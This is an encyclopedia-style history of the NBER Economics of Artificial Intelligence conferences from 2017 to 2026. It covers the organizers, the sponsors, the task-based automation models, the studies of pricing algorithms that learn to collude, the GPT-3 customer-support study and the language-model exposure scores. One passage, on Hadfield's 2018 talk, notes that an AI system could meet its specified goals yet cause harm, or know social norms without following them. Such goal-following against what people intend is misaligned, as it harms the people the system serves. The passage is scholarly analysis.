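# The NBER Economics of Artificial Intelligence conferences, 2018 to 2026

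## The 2017 meeting, the organizers and the conferences that followed from it

At the NBER Economics of Artificial Intelligence conferences, economists present research on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects work, growth, prices, firms and government. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, started the series with a meeting in Toronto in September 2017. Catherine Tucker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) became the fourth organizer in 2018. All the meetings have been in Toronto except for two years on Zoom and a 2025 meeting at Stanford University, which may not be part of the series.

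The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) is a private non-profit organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its affiliates are mostly university professors, and conference programs list them with "and NBER" after their university's name. The NBER runs conferences, publishes books and circulates working papers, complete papers that no journal has yet accepted. An economics paper can take years to reach a journal, so specialists often first see a result in a working paper or conference talk. The NBER's call for papers for the 2026 meeting, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, required completed papers by early June and excluded any that would be in print by September.

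Attendance at all NBER conferences is by invitation (NBER, *Digital Economics and AI Meeting, Spring 2025*, 2025). The organizers normally assign each paper a discussant, a researcher who comments on it publicly right after the talk. At the 2023 meeting, authors had 20 minutes, discussants 10 and the audience 15 (NBER, 2023). The NBER also expects its authors to analyze policies without recommending any, and Agrawal, Gans and colleagues state the same aim in their *Introduction* to the papers of the 2024 meeting.

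### The organizers

All three Toronto founders teach at the Rotman School of Management, the university's business school. *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first conference volume, lists Agrawal as professor of entrepreneurship, Gans as professor of strategic management and Goldfarb as professor of marketing. Goldfarb's chair is in Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare. The three wrote *Prediction Machines* (2018), a book for general readers and managers, and *Power and Prediction* (2022).

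Agrawal also founded the Creative Destruction Lab, a University of Toronto program that helps very young companies, and Gans is its chief economist. The Lab sponsored several of the early meetings. Agrawal and Gans also have financial interests in the subject. In their disclosure statements, they report book royalties, paid speaking and consulting, and shares in technology companies or start-ups. None of this is unusual for business school professors.

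Tucker came from a neighboring field, the economics of digitization, which studies what happens to markets when information becomes cheap to store, copy and send. She is the Sloan Distinguished Professor of Management at MIT and produced the book *The Economics of Privacy* with Goldfarb. She also spoke about privacy as an invited speaker in 2017. According to the abstract in the NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), what is new about AI and privacy comes from three properties of data: they persist, firms can use them for purposes nobody had in mind when collecting them, and they spill over, so that one person's records can reveal something about another person.

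### The 2017 agenda

Economists had written little about AI by 2017, and much of their evidence concerned factory robots. The organizers used the internet as a warning in their invitation, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reprint in their *Introduction* to the 2019 volume. The organizers asked guests to imagine that it was 1995 and the internet was about to transform industries, and to consider what would have happened to research on the internet if leading economists had met then to plan it. They were convening "a group of 30 leading economists" to set an agenda for the next 20 years of work on AI.

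So each speaker wrote up ideas on a topic within his or her expertise instead of bringing a finished study. Several talks on the NBER's program for *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) have titles that only name a topic, such as "Trade" and "Market Design". Joseph Stiglitz spoke on income distribution, Daniel Kahneman was a discussant, and Lawrence Summers sat on a policy panel. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, three of the computer scientists behind modern machine learning, were on a dinner panel. Agrawal and colleagues write that these guests gave the economists context on what the technology could do and might soon do.

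The resulting agenda has four themes:

1. AI as a general purpose technology
2. Growth, jobs and inequality
3. Machine learning and economic regulation
4. The effect of AI on research in economics

A general purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that leads to other inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Electric motors saved factories some energy, but most of the productivity gain came later, because owners could lay out their factories differently and build them in different places. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson used this history to help explain why measured productivity growth had halved over the previous decade even as AI systems matched people at more and more tasks. They weighed four explanations: the hopes for AI were false, the statistics missed the gains, a few firms captured the gains at others' expense, or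 the gains were delayed. They judged delay the biggest reason, since firms first have to reorganize, train people and invent new processes, and national statistics measure most of that spending poorly. They estimated that in the last wave of computerization, such intangible investments were about ten times as large as the spending on hardware.

The argument is good, but it was hard to test at the time, because low growth in 2017 was what one would expect whether AI was a general purpose technology in its early years or a disappointment. Rebecca Henderson, the discussant, accepted the thesis and thought the authors had, if anything, underrated the trouble ahead. She was as worried about the transition for society as about the one inside firms.

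Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled AI as machines taking over a widening range of tasks. They found that when some activities become very productive, they shrink as a share of spending, and economic growth comes to depend on whatever is essential and still hard to improve. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. According to Agrawal and colleagues, it could hold back growth even with an AI that improves itself.

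David Autor and Anna Salomons presented data from 19 countries over more than 35 years. Employment fell in industries whose productivity rose, but total employment generally grew when a country's overall productivity rose, because people spent their higher incomes in other industries. The new jobs were disproportionately in services that employ highly skilled workers, so the finding is less reassuring for people without those skills. It also reflects the technology of those decades, and in 2017 it was an open question whether AI would affect employment in the same way.

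The chapters on regulation deal with single markets rather than the whole economy, as does Tucker's work on privacy. The chapters on economics itself start from the fact that machine learning researchers judge a model by how well it predicts data it was not trained on, while economists more often want to know what would happen if a policy changed. A model can be excellent at prediction and still be useless for answering that question. Susan Athey surveyed the early attempts to combine the two approaches.

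### Prediction and judgment

The organizers have used the same account of AI since their 2017 paper. They treat recent AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, by which they mean using available information to fill in missing information. To decide what to do, somebody must also work out what each outcome is worth, which the organizers call judgment.

In the model, a person chooses between a safe action, whose payoff is the same in every state of the world, and a risky action, whose payoff depends on the state. The person has to work out the payoffs state by state, which takes effort, whereas textbook models assume that the person already knows them.

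Take a bank with a loan applicant (the figures are invented). Refusing is the safe action and earns nothing. Lending earns $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if the borrower defaults. If *p* is the chance of default, lending is worth on average

1,000 × (1 − *p*) − 6,000 × *p* = 1,000 − 7,000*p*

dollars, so the bank should lend when *p* is below one in seven, or about 14%. Now suppose the manager thinks harder and concludes that a borrower who repays will bring another $1,500 of later business, which a refusal would lose. Lending is then worth 2,500 − 8,500*p*, and the cutoff rises to about 29%. For an applicant with a 20% chance of default, the value of lending goes from a loss of $400 to a gain of $800. The forecast is the same in both cases, and the decision has flipped.

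The example also shows why cheaper prediction can make judgment more valuable. Suppose that before the bank had a forecasting program, it knew only that 10% of applicants default. It would have lent to everybody under either valuation, so the manager's extra thought would have changed nothing. The program sorts the same applicants into two-thirds with a 5% risk and one-third with a 20% risk. Whether the bank lends to the riskier third now depends on how much it values a customer who stays. In roughly this sense, the paper finds that prediction and judgment are complements, as long as judgment is not too difficult.

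The NBER's abstract adds that in complex settings with a great many possible states, how better prediction affects the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether the better predictions let people fully automate the decision.

Andrea Prat, the paper's discussant, gave the example of university admissions. A university can train an algorithm on past students to predict which applicants will get high grades. But nobody at the university knows how much admitting people with high grades contributes to its long-term goals, and in Prat's view AI cannot answer that question.

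Kahneman was less sure that people would keep this part of the work. In the last sentence of the 2019 volume, he doubts that there is much people can do that computers will not eventually do too. If he is right, the split between machine prediction and human judgment is temporary. The model would still apply, since the arithmetic above does not require the manager to be human, but it would no longer support the reassuring reading that people keep the valuable half of the work.

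### The meetings from 2017 to 2026

| Year | Date | Place | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | September 13–14 | Toronto | A research agenda for the economics of AI |
| 2018 | September 13–14 | Toronto | General |
| 2019 | September 26–27 | Toronto | General |
| 2020 | September 24–25 | Zoom | General |
| 2021 | September 23–24 | Zoom | General, with sessions built on propositions |
| 2022 | September 22–23 | Toronto | One general day, one day on health care |
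| 2023 | September 22 | Toronto | General |
| 2024 | September 19–20 | Toronto | Political economy |
| 2025 | September 18–19 | Stanford, California | Transformative AI (a workshop; see below) |
| 2026 | September 23–24 (as announced) | Toronto | AI in China |

The NBER's count of ten conferences includes the 2017 meeting. One of the organizers called the 2019 conference the third in a post on the blog Digitopoly (2019), Agrawal and colleagues call the 2024 conference the eighth, and the NBER announced the 2026 conference as the "10th annual". By this count, the 2025 conference was the ninth.

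The obvious candidate for the ninth conference is the workshop on transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the whole economy, at Stanford that September. But the NBER's page for the workshop doesn't number it and lists a different set of organizers: Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Erik Brynjolfsson. The *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, which opens the book of its papers, calls it an NBER conference but doesn't number it either. No source shows whether the NBER counts it as the ninth. The arithmetic, the month and a shared Sloan grant all suggest that it does, but whoever wrote "10th annual" may simply have counted the years.

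### Who paid

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American philanthropy that funds research in science and economics, supported every meeting for which the NBER names a sponsor. In 2017 the other sponsors were the NBER's own digitization initiative, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and the Creative Destruction Lab. Sloan, CIFAR and the Lab were sponsors again in 2018, according to the NBER's report on *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). For 2019 and 2020 the NBER lists only Sloan and the Lab.

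Sloan's records show that in 2018 it awarded the NBER $914,250 for three more annual conferences and for training young researchers, under the heading *To develop an active and diverse research community* (2018). This is almost certainly the 2018 grant that the NBER credits for the 2019 and 2020 meetings. The next award, *To facilitate, promote, and diversify scholarly research* (2021), was $289,788 for the fall 2022 conference. The plan was to cover national security, infrastructure and health, but only health got its own day in the NBER's program for the *Economics of Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2022). The 2021 meeting falls between the two grants, and the NBER's program for that year's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2021) lists no sponsor. That meeting was held on Zoom, so it may have cost little.

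The largest grant, $974,520, came in 2023. Sloan had been funding two NBER groups, one on digitization since 2010 and one on AI since 2017. It explained in *To study the Economics of Digitization and of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that it could not fund both indefinitely, so the two groups merged under Tucker and Goldfarb. The NBER credits the 2023 grant for the 2023 and 2024 meetings and for the Stanford workshop. For the 2024 meeting it also credits an older Sloan grant of $814,373, *To advance research on the economics of digitization* (2020).

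The three grants of 2018, 2021 and 2023 come to about $2.18 million, which paid for doctoral workshops and, after the merger, meetings on digital economics in general, as well as the conferences. The 2017 meeting came before all three grants. Sloan may have funded it indirectly, since it gave the digitization group $724,000 that year under *To organize and support innovative research on the economics of digitization* (2017), and AI was among that group's listed topics.

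The first corporate sponsors were Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which joined Sloan in 2023. Microsoft contributed again in 2024, as did the TD Management and Data Analytics Lab, and it helped fund the Stanford workshop in 2025. The NBER's conference pages do not give the amounts. Microsoft sells AI products, so it has a direct interest in the findings. The call for the 2026 conference mentions only Sloan.

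## From invited agenda to debated papers, 2018 to 2021

The 2017 speakers had mostly discussed what economists should study. In September 2018, the organizers mixed such talks with finished research. The NBER's program lists 21 presentations over two days, and several of the senior speakers used theirs to suggest an idea.

Paul Romer, who won the Nobel prize in economics the following month, wanted to use machine learning as a "wind tunnel" for education. If programs learned to read in roughly the way people do, researchers could screen teaching methods on them before trying the best ones on students. Romer's test case was whether a more regular English spelling would make reading easier to learn, which would be very hard to study with students.

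Edmund Phelps distinguished robots that add to the workforce from robots that make each worker more productive. In his model, a one-time addition of the first kind lowers wages at first, but wages recover as the capital stock grows. The second kind could raise or lower wages. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, thought a shortage of workers caused by demographic change was the more likely problem over the next 25 to 30 years.

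Bo Cowgill of Columbia University presented results from a study of judges in Broward County, Florida, who see a program's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The program calculates a continuous score, but the judges see only "low", "medium" or "high", so Cowgill could compare defendants just above a cutoff with nearly identical defendants just below it. According to the NBER's abstract, those just above it spent an average of ten extra days in jail before trial, and the extra time was associated with slightly more reoffending.

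### How the format changed

By 2019, completed papers filled most of the program. The NBER's program lists two kinds of session. Regular sessions had the same timing as in 2023 (20, 10 and 15 minutes). In short-paper sessions, three papers on one theme shared a discussant. Each presenter had 10 minutes, and discussion and questions took 15 minutes each.

It is unclear when the organizers began to choose papers through an open call. None of the programs from 2018 to 2021 mentions one. The 2019 program included many completed papers from authors outside the NBER, which suggests a call, but the organizers could have invited those authors.

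The NBER listed about 120 participants for 2019. Most were economists or business school researchers, a few of them employed by Google or Amazon. The guests from outside economics included Geoffrey Hinton; Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning in medicine; and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, and Abraham Heifets, the head of the drug discovery company Atomwise, spoke at lunch.

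These guests changed at least part of the discussion. Jurvetson and Clark both told the economists that progress in AI was coming more from growth in computing power than from algorithms or data. Goldfarb wrote on Digitopoly that economists had been debating whether large stores of data protect big firms from competition, but that economies of scale in computing might matter more.

Juan Mateos-Garcia of the British innovation foundation Nesta described the 2019 meeting, in which he took part, in *The Economics of AI Today* (The Gradient, 2020). He complained that most papers treated AI as a shock from outside the economy, even though companies produce it with data, computers and skilled labor. He also wrote that the macroeconomic papers paid little attention to AI that fails, and that the political questions raised in 2017 had largely dropped out.

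In 2020 the meeting moved to Zoom. According to the NBER's program, authors and discussants began each day with three rounds of small-group meetings before the large sessions. Presumably the organizers wanted to replace some of the conversation people have between sessions.

Computer scientists were also among the authors. Emma Pierson, Jure Leskovec and three co-authors studied why underserved patients report more knee pain than their X-rays seem to justify. Radiologists' standard grades explained only 9% of the racial gap in pain. The researchers trained a program to predict the pain that patients reported instead of the grade a radiologist would give, and its predictions explained 43% of the gap, according to the NBER's abstract. Much of the pain therefore came from problems in the knee that the standard grades did not capture. The improvement came from choosing a better thing to predict,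 which in the organizers' terms is judgment.

For 2021, also on Zoom, the organizers built the sessions around seven propositions:

1. AI will reduce the total number of jobs
2. From a welfare perspective, AI adoption is too slow
3. AI will make financial markets significantly more efficient
4. AI will substantially reduce competition
5. AI will substantially increase income inequality
6. AI will substantively change the skills needed in the workplace of the future
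7. AI will benefit larger cities at the expense of smaller cities and rural areas

Each proposition had two or three papers and two discussants. According to the NBER's program, presenters and discussants had 10 minutes each, and the audience had 20. Some papers did little to settle whether their proposition was true. Under the proposition on inequality, for example, one paper was about using mobile phone data to decide who should receive humanitarian aid.

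The organizers also asked participants to fill out a survey, "Economists' Views on the Future of AI", during a break on the first day. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia presented the results two hours later. The results seem never to have been published. At the end of 2025, Korinek's page of the same name still listed preliminary results as coming soon. It would be useful to know what these economists expected a year before ChatGPT.

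### Automation and new tasks

The conferences had the best-developed theory for the first of the seven propositions, on jobs. Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University had presented that theory in 2018. In their task-based model, production is a set of tasks, and people do some of them while machines do the rest. Automation moves a task from people to machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But people also invent new tasks that they do better than machines, and this reinstatement effect raises the demand for labor again.

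In an invented example of how the two effects interact, an economy has ten tasks, each with an equal share of spending, and people do six of them. Output is 100, so wages total 60. Then a machine takes over one of those six tasks.

- If output rises to 110, people earn half of it, or 55. Workers as a group have lost, although the economy has grown.
- If the machine is so good that output rises to 130, they earn 65 and have gained.
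- If output rises to 110 and somebody then invents an eleventh task that only people can do, people do six tasks of eleven. With equal spending on all eleven, wages are back at 60 even if output rises no further.

Automation lowers labor's *share* of income in every case, but total wages fall only if output rises too little (less than 20% in this example). Economists who use the model therefore worry about mediocre AI, which can replace workers but adds little to output.

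Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to estimate the two effects for the United States. They attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Because nobody records tasks moving from people to machines, they inferred the movement from industry statistics such as labor's share of income. Other changes, such as growing market power, can also lower that share.

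At the 2019 meeting, the discussant Patrick Francois called the model the canonical framework for studying AI's effects. Restrepo had taught it to graduate students at a workshop the day before, according to the workshop program (NBER 2019). But Timothy Bresnahan of Stanford objected that the model misses the bigger picture, and the organizers held a panel on the question with Bresnahan, Restrepo and David Autor of MIT.

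Bresnahan was concerned with competition between whole systems of production. A bookshop may close, for example, because its customers have moved to an online store that sells books in a different way. The bookshop never automated a task, and a list of the bookseller's tasks would have given little warning of the closure. Goldfarb wrote on Digitopoly that the task-based model helps with the demand for labor but provides little insight into competition between systems. That seems fair, and it means the model is most useful where AI enters a firm without changing what the firm does.

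Autor raised a second problem. The model implies that firms should be inventing new tasks for men with little education, whose job prospects have worsened since the 1980s. With a few exceptions, such as driving for Uber, they aren't. Autor and Anna Salomons had looked for new tasks in the job titles that the US Census has added since the 1950s. In the early decades, most new titles were in middle-income occupations. More recently they have been in highly skilled work, such as software development, or in low-paid personal services. Reinstatement therefore doesn't necessarily benefit the people whom machines displaced.

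Acemoglu, Autor, Restrepo and Jonathon Hazell presented the first large test using data on AI itself at the 2020 meeting. They used nearly all US online job postings from 2010 onward, and called a workplace exposed if its 2010 postings listed skills that AI could replace. Exposed workplaces advertised fewer of the jobs at risk from AI and more of the others, and the two changes canceled out almost exactly. They also found some evidence, described as "suggestive" in the NBER's abstract, that when one employer advertised more AI jobs, other local employers advertised fewer jobs overall.

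As of 2026, whether AI will reduce the total number of jobs is still unsettled. Planet Money's *What America's top economists are saying about AI and inequality* (2025) reports that research at the American Economic Association's January 2025 meeting suggested mass job losses were not happening yet. A news article quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that most economists still see little disruption but have begun to take seriously the idea that it could come soon.

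Karger and Kuusela (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 leading economists as well as AI experts, forecasters and the general public. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly it would arrive, so better forecasts of the technology alone would not settle the disagreement.

Acemoglu and Restrepo were among five economists who expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs, in a survey of 15 that Chandar describes in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*. Eight expected no net change and two expected growth. All 15 expected AI to raise productivity.

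### Pricing programs that learn to collude

Companies increasingly let software set their prices. Competition law in the United States and Europe forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, but two programs might settle on high prices without an agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this in a simulated market in *Q-Learning to cooperate* (2018). Two firms sell similar products, and each lets a program choose its price from 15 options, ranging from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price. The competitive price is what the two firms would charge if each maximized its profit given the other's current price. Both programs start with no information about the market.

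The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in and a column for every price it can charge. A situation here is the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table has 225 rows and 15 columns. Each cell holds an estimate of the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the program updates the cell that it has just used:

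new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it tests another. The rule doesn't mention cooperation or even the existence of a rival.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 435 settings of the programs. In 99.9% of sessions the programs settled into stable behavior, usually with prices above the competitive level. To measure how far above, the researchers used an index of extra profit:

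profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose a firm would earn $100 under competition and $150 if the two firms acted as a single monopoly. If it earns $129, its profit gain is 29 ÷ 50, or 58%. This is close to the average of 57.7% in the 2018 results, which ranged from 12.7% to 99.1% depending on the settings. The average dropped to about 48% when one firm had higher costs, and to 36% when customers preferred one firm's product.

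High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a badly trained program might not have discovered that undercutting its rival is profitable. So the researchers waited until the programs had finished learning, then forced one to cut its price to the competitive level. The other cut its own price in response, and then both prices gradually rose again. A temporary price war like this makes undercutting unprofitable, and it is how economists expect a human cartel to hold together. The response is stronger evidence of collusion than the high prices, because it shows that the programs had learned a strategy that keeps prices high.

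The main objection is that the programs learned very slowly, taking 1.6 million periods on average, or more than 4,000 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day. Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that such programs would have to be trained before being put to use. A computer can train them in minutes, but a firm that trains its program alone has to guess how its rival's program will behave.

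The result also depends on the type of program a company uses. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied this in "Artificial Intelligence and Pricing: The Impact of Algorithm Design", a paper from the 2021 meeting that appears in the NBER's *Conferences, Fall 2021* (2021). They compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what other prices would have earned. When the programs ignored future profits, those that considered other prices priced competitively, while those that learned only from the price they charged could end up near the monopoly price.

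Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied the question in a real market and presented their results in 2020. Pricing software became widely available to German gasoline stations by mid-2017. The researchers had detailed data on the stations' prices but did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing behavior changed abruptly in ways typical of software. They found many such changes around the time the software became available.

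Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, and a station might buy it because its local market is changing. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions by the brand's headquarters to predict whether a station would adopt. Headquarters decide for many stations at once, so conditions around any one station should have little influence on the decision.

In the 2020 estimates, adoption raised margins (the gap between the price of fuel and its cost to the station) by 12%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted, but rose by nearly 30% if both did. The revised paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024, reports the same pattern. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted.

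This pattern is the best reason to take the result seriously, because software that merely predicted demand better should also have helped stations with no competitors and lone adopters. But the researchers could not examine the software. Its makers might have designed it to avoid price wars, or rivals might have bought it from the same supplier. Either could raise margins without the programs having learned to collude as they did in the simulation. A brand may also change other things about its stations when it adopts the software.

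The simulation shows that programs can learn to collude, and the German study shows that margins rose when competitors automated their pricing. No study presented at these four meetings connects the two findings by observing real programs as they learn. Lawmakers have started with the easier problem of pricing software that competitors share, which California changed its antitrust law to cover in 2025. That change does not address firms whose programs learn separately, because those firms share no software.

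### Incomplete contracts and regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist then at the University of Toronto, used economics to study AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Her 2018 talk started from the theory of incomplete contracts. No employment contract lists everything an employee should and shouldn't do, because nobody can foresee every situation. The goals engineers give an AI system are incomplete in the same way, so a system can meet them exactly as specified and still do harm.

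Economists have studied how to design contracts that have to leave some things out, and Hadfield thought alignment researchers could use several of their results. But Hadfield put more weight on legal scholars' point that human contracts work despite their gaps because courts, customs and shared culture fill them. A courier with a bonus for speed knows not to drive across a playground, even though the contract never mentions playgrounds. Hadfield proposed that researchers try to build AI that can fill gaps in the same way, by working out what the surrounding society would take its instructions to imply.

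Paul Milgrom, a leading theorist of auctions and contracts, was the discussant. The analogy is limited because the courier understands the rule about playgrounds but also fears losing the job or going to prison, while an AI system may have nothing comparable to lose. It could know a society's norms and still not act on them. Hadfield's proposal mostly addresses how a system would know the norms and does not explain why it would follow them. Societies also disagree about norms, so somebody has to decide which ones the system should follow. Both problems are still open in 2026.

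In 2019 Hadfield returned with Jack Clark to propose regulatory markets for AI. They argued that public regulators lack the flexibility and incentives to keep up with the technology. Under their plan, the government would set measurable goals, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private companies to do the regulating. Competition among these companies would give them a reason to invent better and cheaper methods of supervision.

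Participants asked how the government would keep enough expertise to supervise the regulators, and how to stop the AI industry from capturing them. Capture is the more serious worry, because AI companies that can choose their regulator may choose a lenient one. Clark and Hadfield answer that the government still sets the goals and controls the licenses, so a regulator whose clients cause too many accidents can lose its business. This could work for harms that are common enough to count, such as car crashes or wrongly refused loans. It would work much less well for rare disasters, since a careless regulator could have a perfect record until one happened.

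In another paper in the same session, Yong Suk Lee and colleagues asked managers how different rules would change their plans for AI. General AI rules discouraged managers more than rules for a single industry did, and small firms faced larger barriers. The private regulators in Clark and Hadfield's plan might hinder firms less than ordinary regulation, but nobody had tried the plan, and Goldfarb said at the time only that it "bears unpacking". In 2025, a California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar system in which state-approved private bodies would certify AI developers, who would receive some protection from lawsuits in return.

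## Language models and themed meetings, 2022 to 2026

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, the organizers returned to Toronto for one general day and one day on health care. The NBER's program lists eight papers for the general day, and only one of them studied people working with a language model. Another paper, by Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz, extended the work on pricing programs to auctions. Their learning programs kept bids low when the winner paid its own bid, but not when it paid the second-highest bid.

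The health care day had fewer papers and longer discussions than the general day, where a paper had 40 minutes. Four of the health care sessions lasted 70 minutes, and most had two discussants. Physicians and computer scientists commented alongside economists on medical data, administrative costs, the future of doctors' work and the regulation of medical AI. The main advantage of a theme is that the organizers can invite people who know the industry.

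### An AI assistant for customer support

Lindsey Raymond, Erik Brynjolfsson and Danielle Li presented the language model paper in 2022 as "Augmented Intelligence", and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in 2025 as *Generative AI at Work*. The paper is about a large American software company whose support agents answer technical questions from small businesses by online chat. Most of the agents work in the Philippines. A chat takes about 40 minutes, and agents spend most of that time working out what is wrong.

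The assistant uses OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Its makers trained it further on the company's past chats and gave extra weight to those of the best agents. It suggests replies and links to technical documents. Only the agent sees the suggestions, and the agent can ignore them.

The company introduced the assistant mostly between the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions and the budget was limited, so members of the same team got access at different times. The researchers compared how agents' work changed after they got access with how other agents' work changed over the same months. This controls for lasting differences between agents and for events that affect everyone, such as tax season. The data cover 3 million chats and 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom got access.

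Agents with access to the assistant resolved 0.30 more problems per hour, a 15% increase over the average of 1.97. Ignoring lasting differences between agents raises the estimate to 24%, because the agents who got the assistant were already better. The gain appeared in the first month and lasted. It came partly from finishing chats faster and partly from handling more at once.

The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain. The most skilled also resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. New agents learned faster with the assistant, and those with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

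Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spreads the habits of the best agents to the others. When the assistant's software failed, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This was true mainly of agents who had followed its suggestions closely. So they seem to have learned something, although failures were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

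The study covers one company and has no data on wages or hiring. A company whose new agents learn quickly might hire more of them, or it might need fewer agents in total. The best agents, whose solutions the assistant learns from, came to follow its suggestions as readily as others did, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop producing their own solutions, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from.

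More recent evidence on programmers suggests that such gains can be smaller when measured by finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied several generations of AI coding tools. The tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity*, and downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and release it. This is less of a concern for the customer-support study, because a resolved chat is close to what the company sells.

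Results for whole companies depend on such surrounding work. In a paper presented at the same 2022 meeting, Tania Babina, Alex He and two co-authors found that companies that invested more in AI later grew faster, although such companies differ from others in many ways. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (2026), Babina, He and Renhao Jiang connect early productivity gains from AI to organization capital, the know-how built into how a company works. Organization capital is one of the slow investments that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described in 2017.

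### Exposure to language models

The 2023 meeting lasted one day and had seven papers. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve who had presented at the 2018 conference as an academic, opened it. In *Generative AI, Productivity, the Labor Market, and Choice Behavior* (2023), Cook considered whether generative AI was a general purpose technology and found it promising. Electricity had taken about three decades to raise manufacturing productivity, but Cook expected a shorter delay for generative AI, partly because companies already own so much information technology.

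Cook was cautiously optimistic about jobs. AI would make knowledge workers more productive, and Cook thought companies would probably want more of them as a result. Some workers would still have a hard transition, especially those with narrow skills. Cook also said that AI makes predictions while people make choices, which is close to the organizers' account. Cook wanted more progress on AI systems that can explain their results, because people who can appeal a decision are entitled to know how it was made.

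*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), presented later that morning, estimated how much of American work language models could speed up. It is probably the paper that has most influenced public discussion of AI and jobs. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which sells such models.

They started from O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Human annotators and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, each put the tasks into three groups:

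- **Exposed directly:** a language model alone could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality.
- **Exposed through software:** a language model could do so only with additional software built around it.
- **Not exposed:** neither would halve the time.

An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that are exposed. The researchers calculated it three ways, counting tasks exposed through software as zero, one-half or one. If two of an occupation's ten tasks are directly exposed and four are exposed through software, its exposure is 20%, 40% or 60%. The choice greatly affects how many jobs count as more than half exposed.

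The version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in *Science* estimates that language models alone could affect more than half the tasks in about 1.8% of jobs. That share rises to just over 46% when current and likely future software counts in full. The best-known figures, from the 2023 working paper, give software half weight. By that measure, about 80% of workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected.

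Better-paid occupations are generally more exposed, unlike in earlier waves of automation, which mostly affected routine work. Occupations that rely on writing and programming tend to be highly exposed, while those that rely on science and critical thinking tend to be less so. Knowledge at Wharton lists interpreters, poets and proofreaders among the highly exposed workers, and cooks, carpenters and motorcycle mechanics among those with little exposure.

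Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not separate tasks in which AI would help a worker from tasks in which it would replace one. They also did not predict how soon companies would adopt the technology, so their exposure estimates are not forecasts of job losses. They estimated that 80% of workers "could" have tasks affected, but Cook said in the speech that 80% "will see at least some of their tasks transformed".

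Even if every employer adopted AI, employment would depend on demand. If an occupation spends half its hours on exposed tasks and AI halves the time those tasks take, the same output needs only 75% of the hours. If customers buy no more, a quarter of the work disappears. If lower prices lead them to buy a third more, total hours do not change, and if they buy more than that, employment grows. Cook's optimism about knowledge workers depends on a strong response in demand, which the exposure scores do not measure.

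Researchers have since used the scores to look for effects on employment. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen combined them with records from ADP, a large American payroll company, in a 2025 paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. In the first version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the most exposed occupations had no such decline. The researchers controlled for events that affect a whole company, but the end of the hiring boom in technology may still have hurt beginners most.

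In their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. They could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%, but their data end in 2024, and an average over all ages could hide losses among young workers.

The American result can be reconciled with the customer-support study, in which beginners gained most from AI. An assistant that contains the knowledge of experienced workers makes beginners more productive, but it may also let experienced workers do without beginners.

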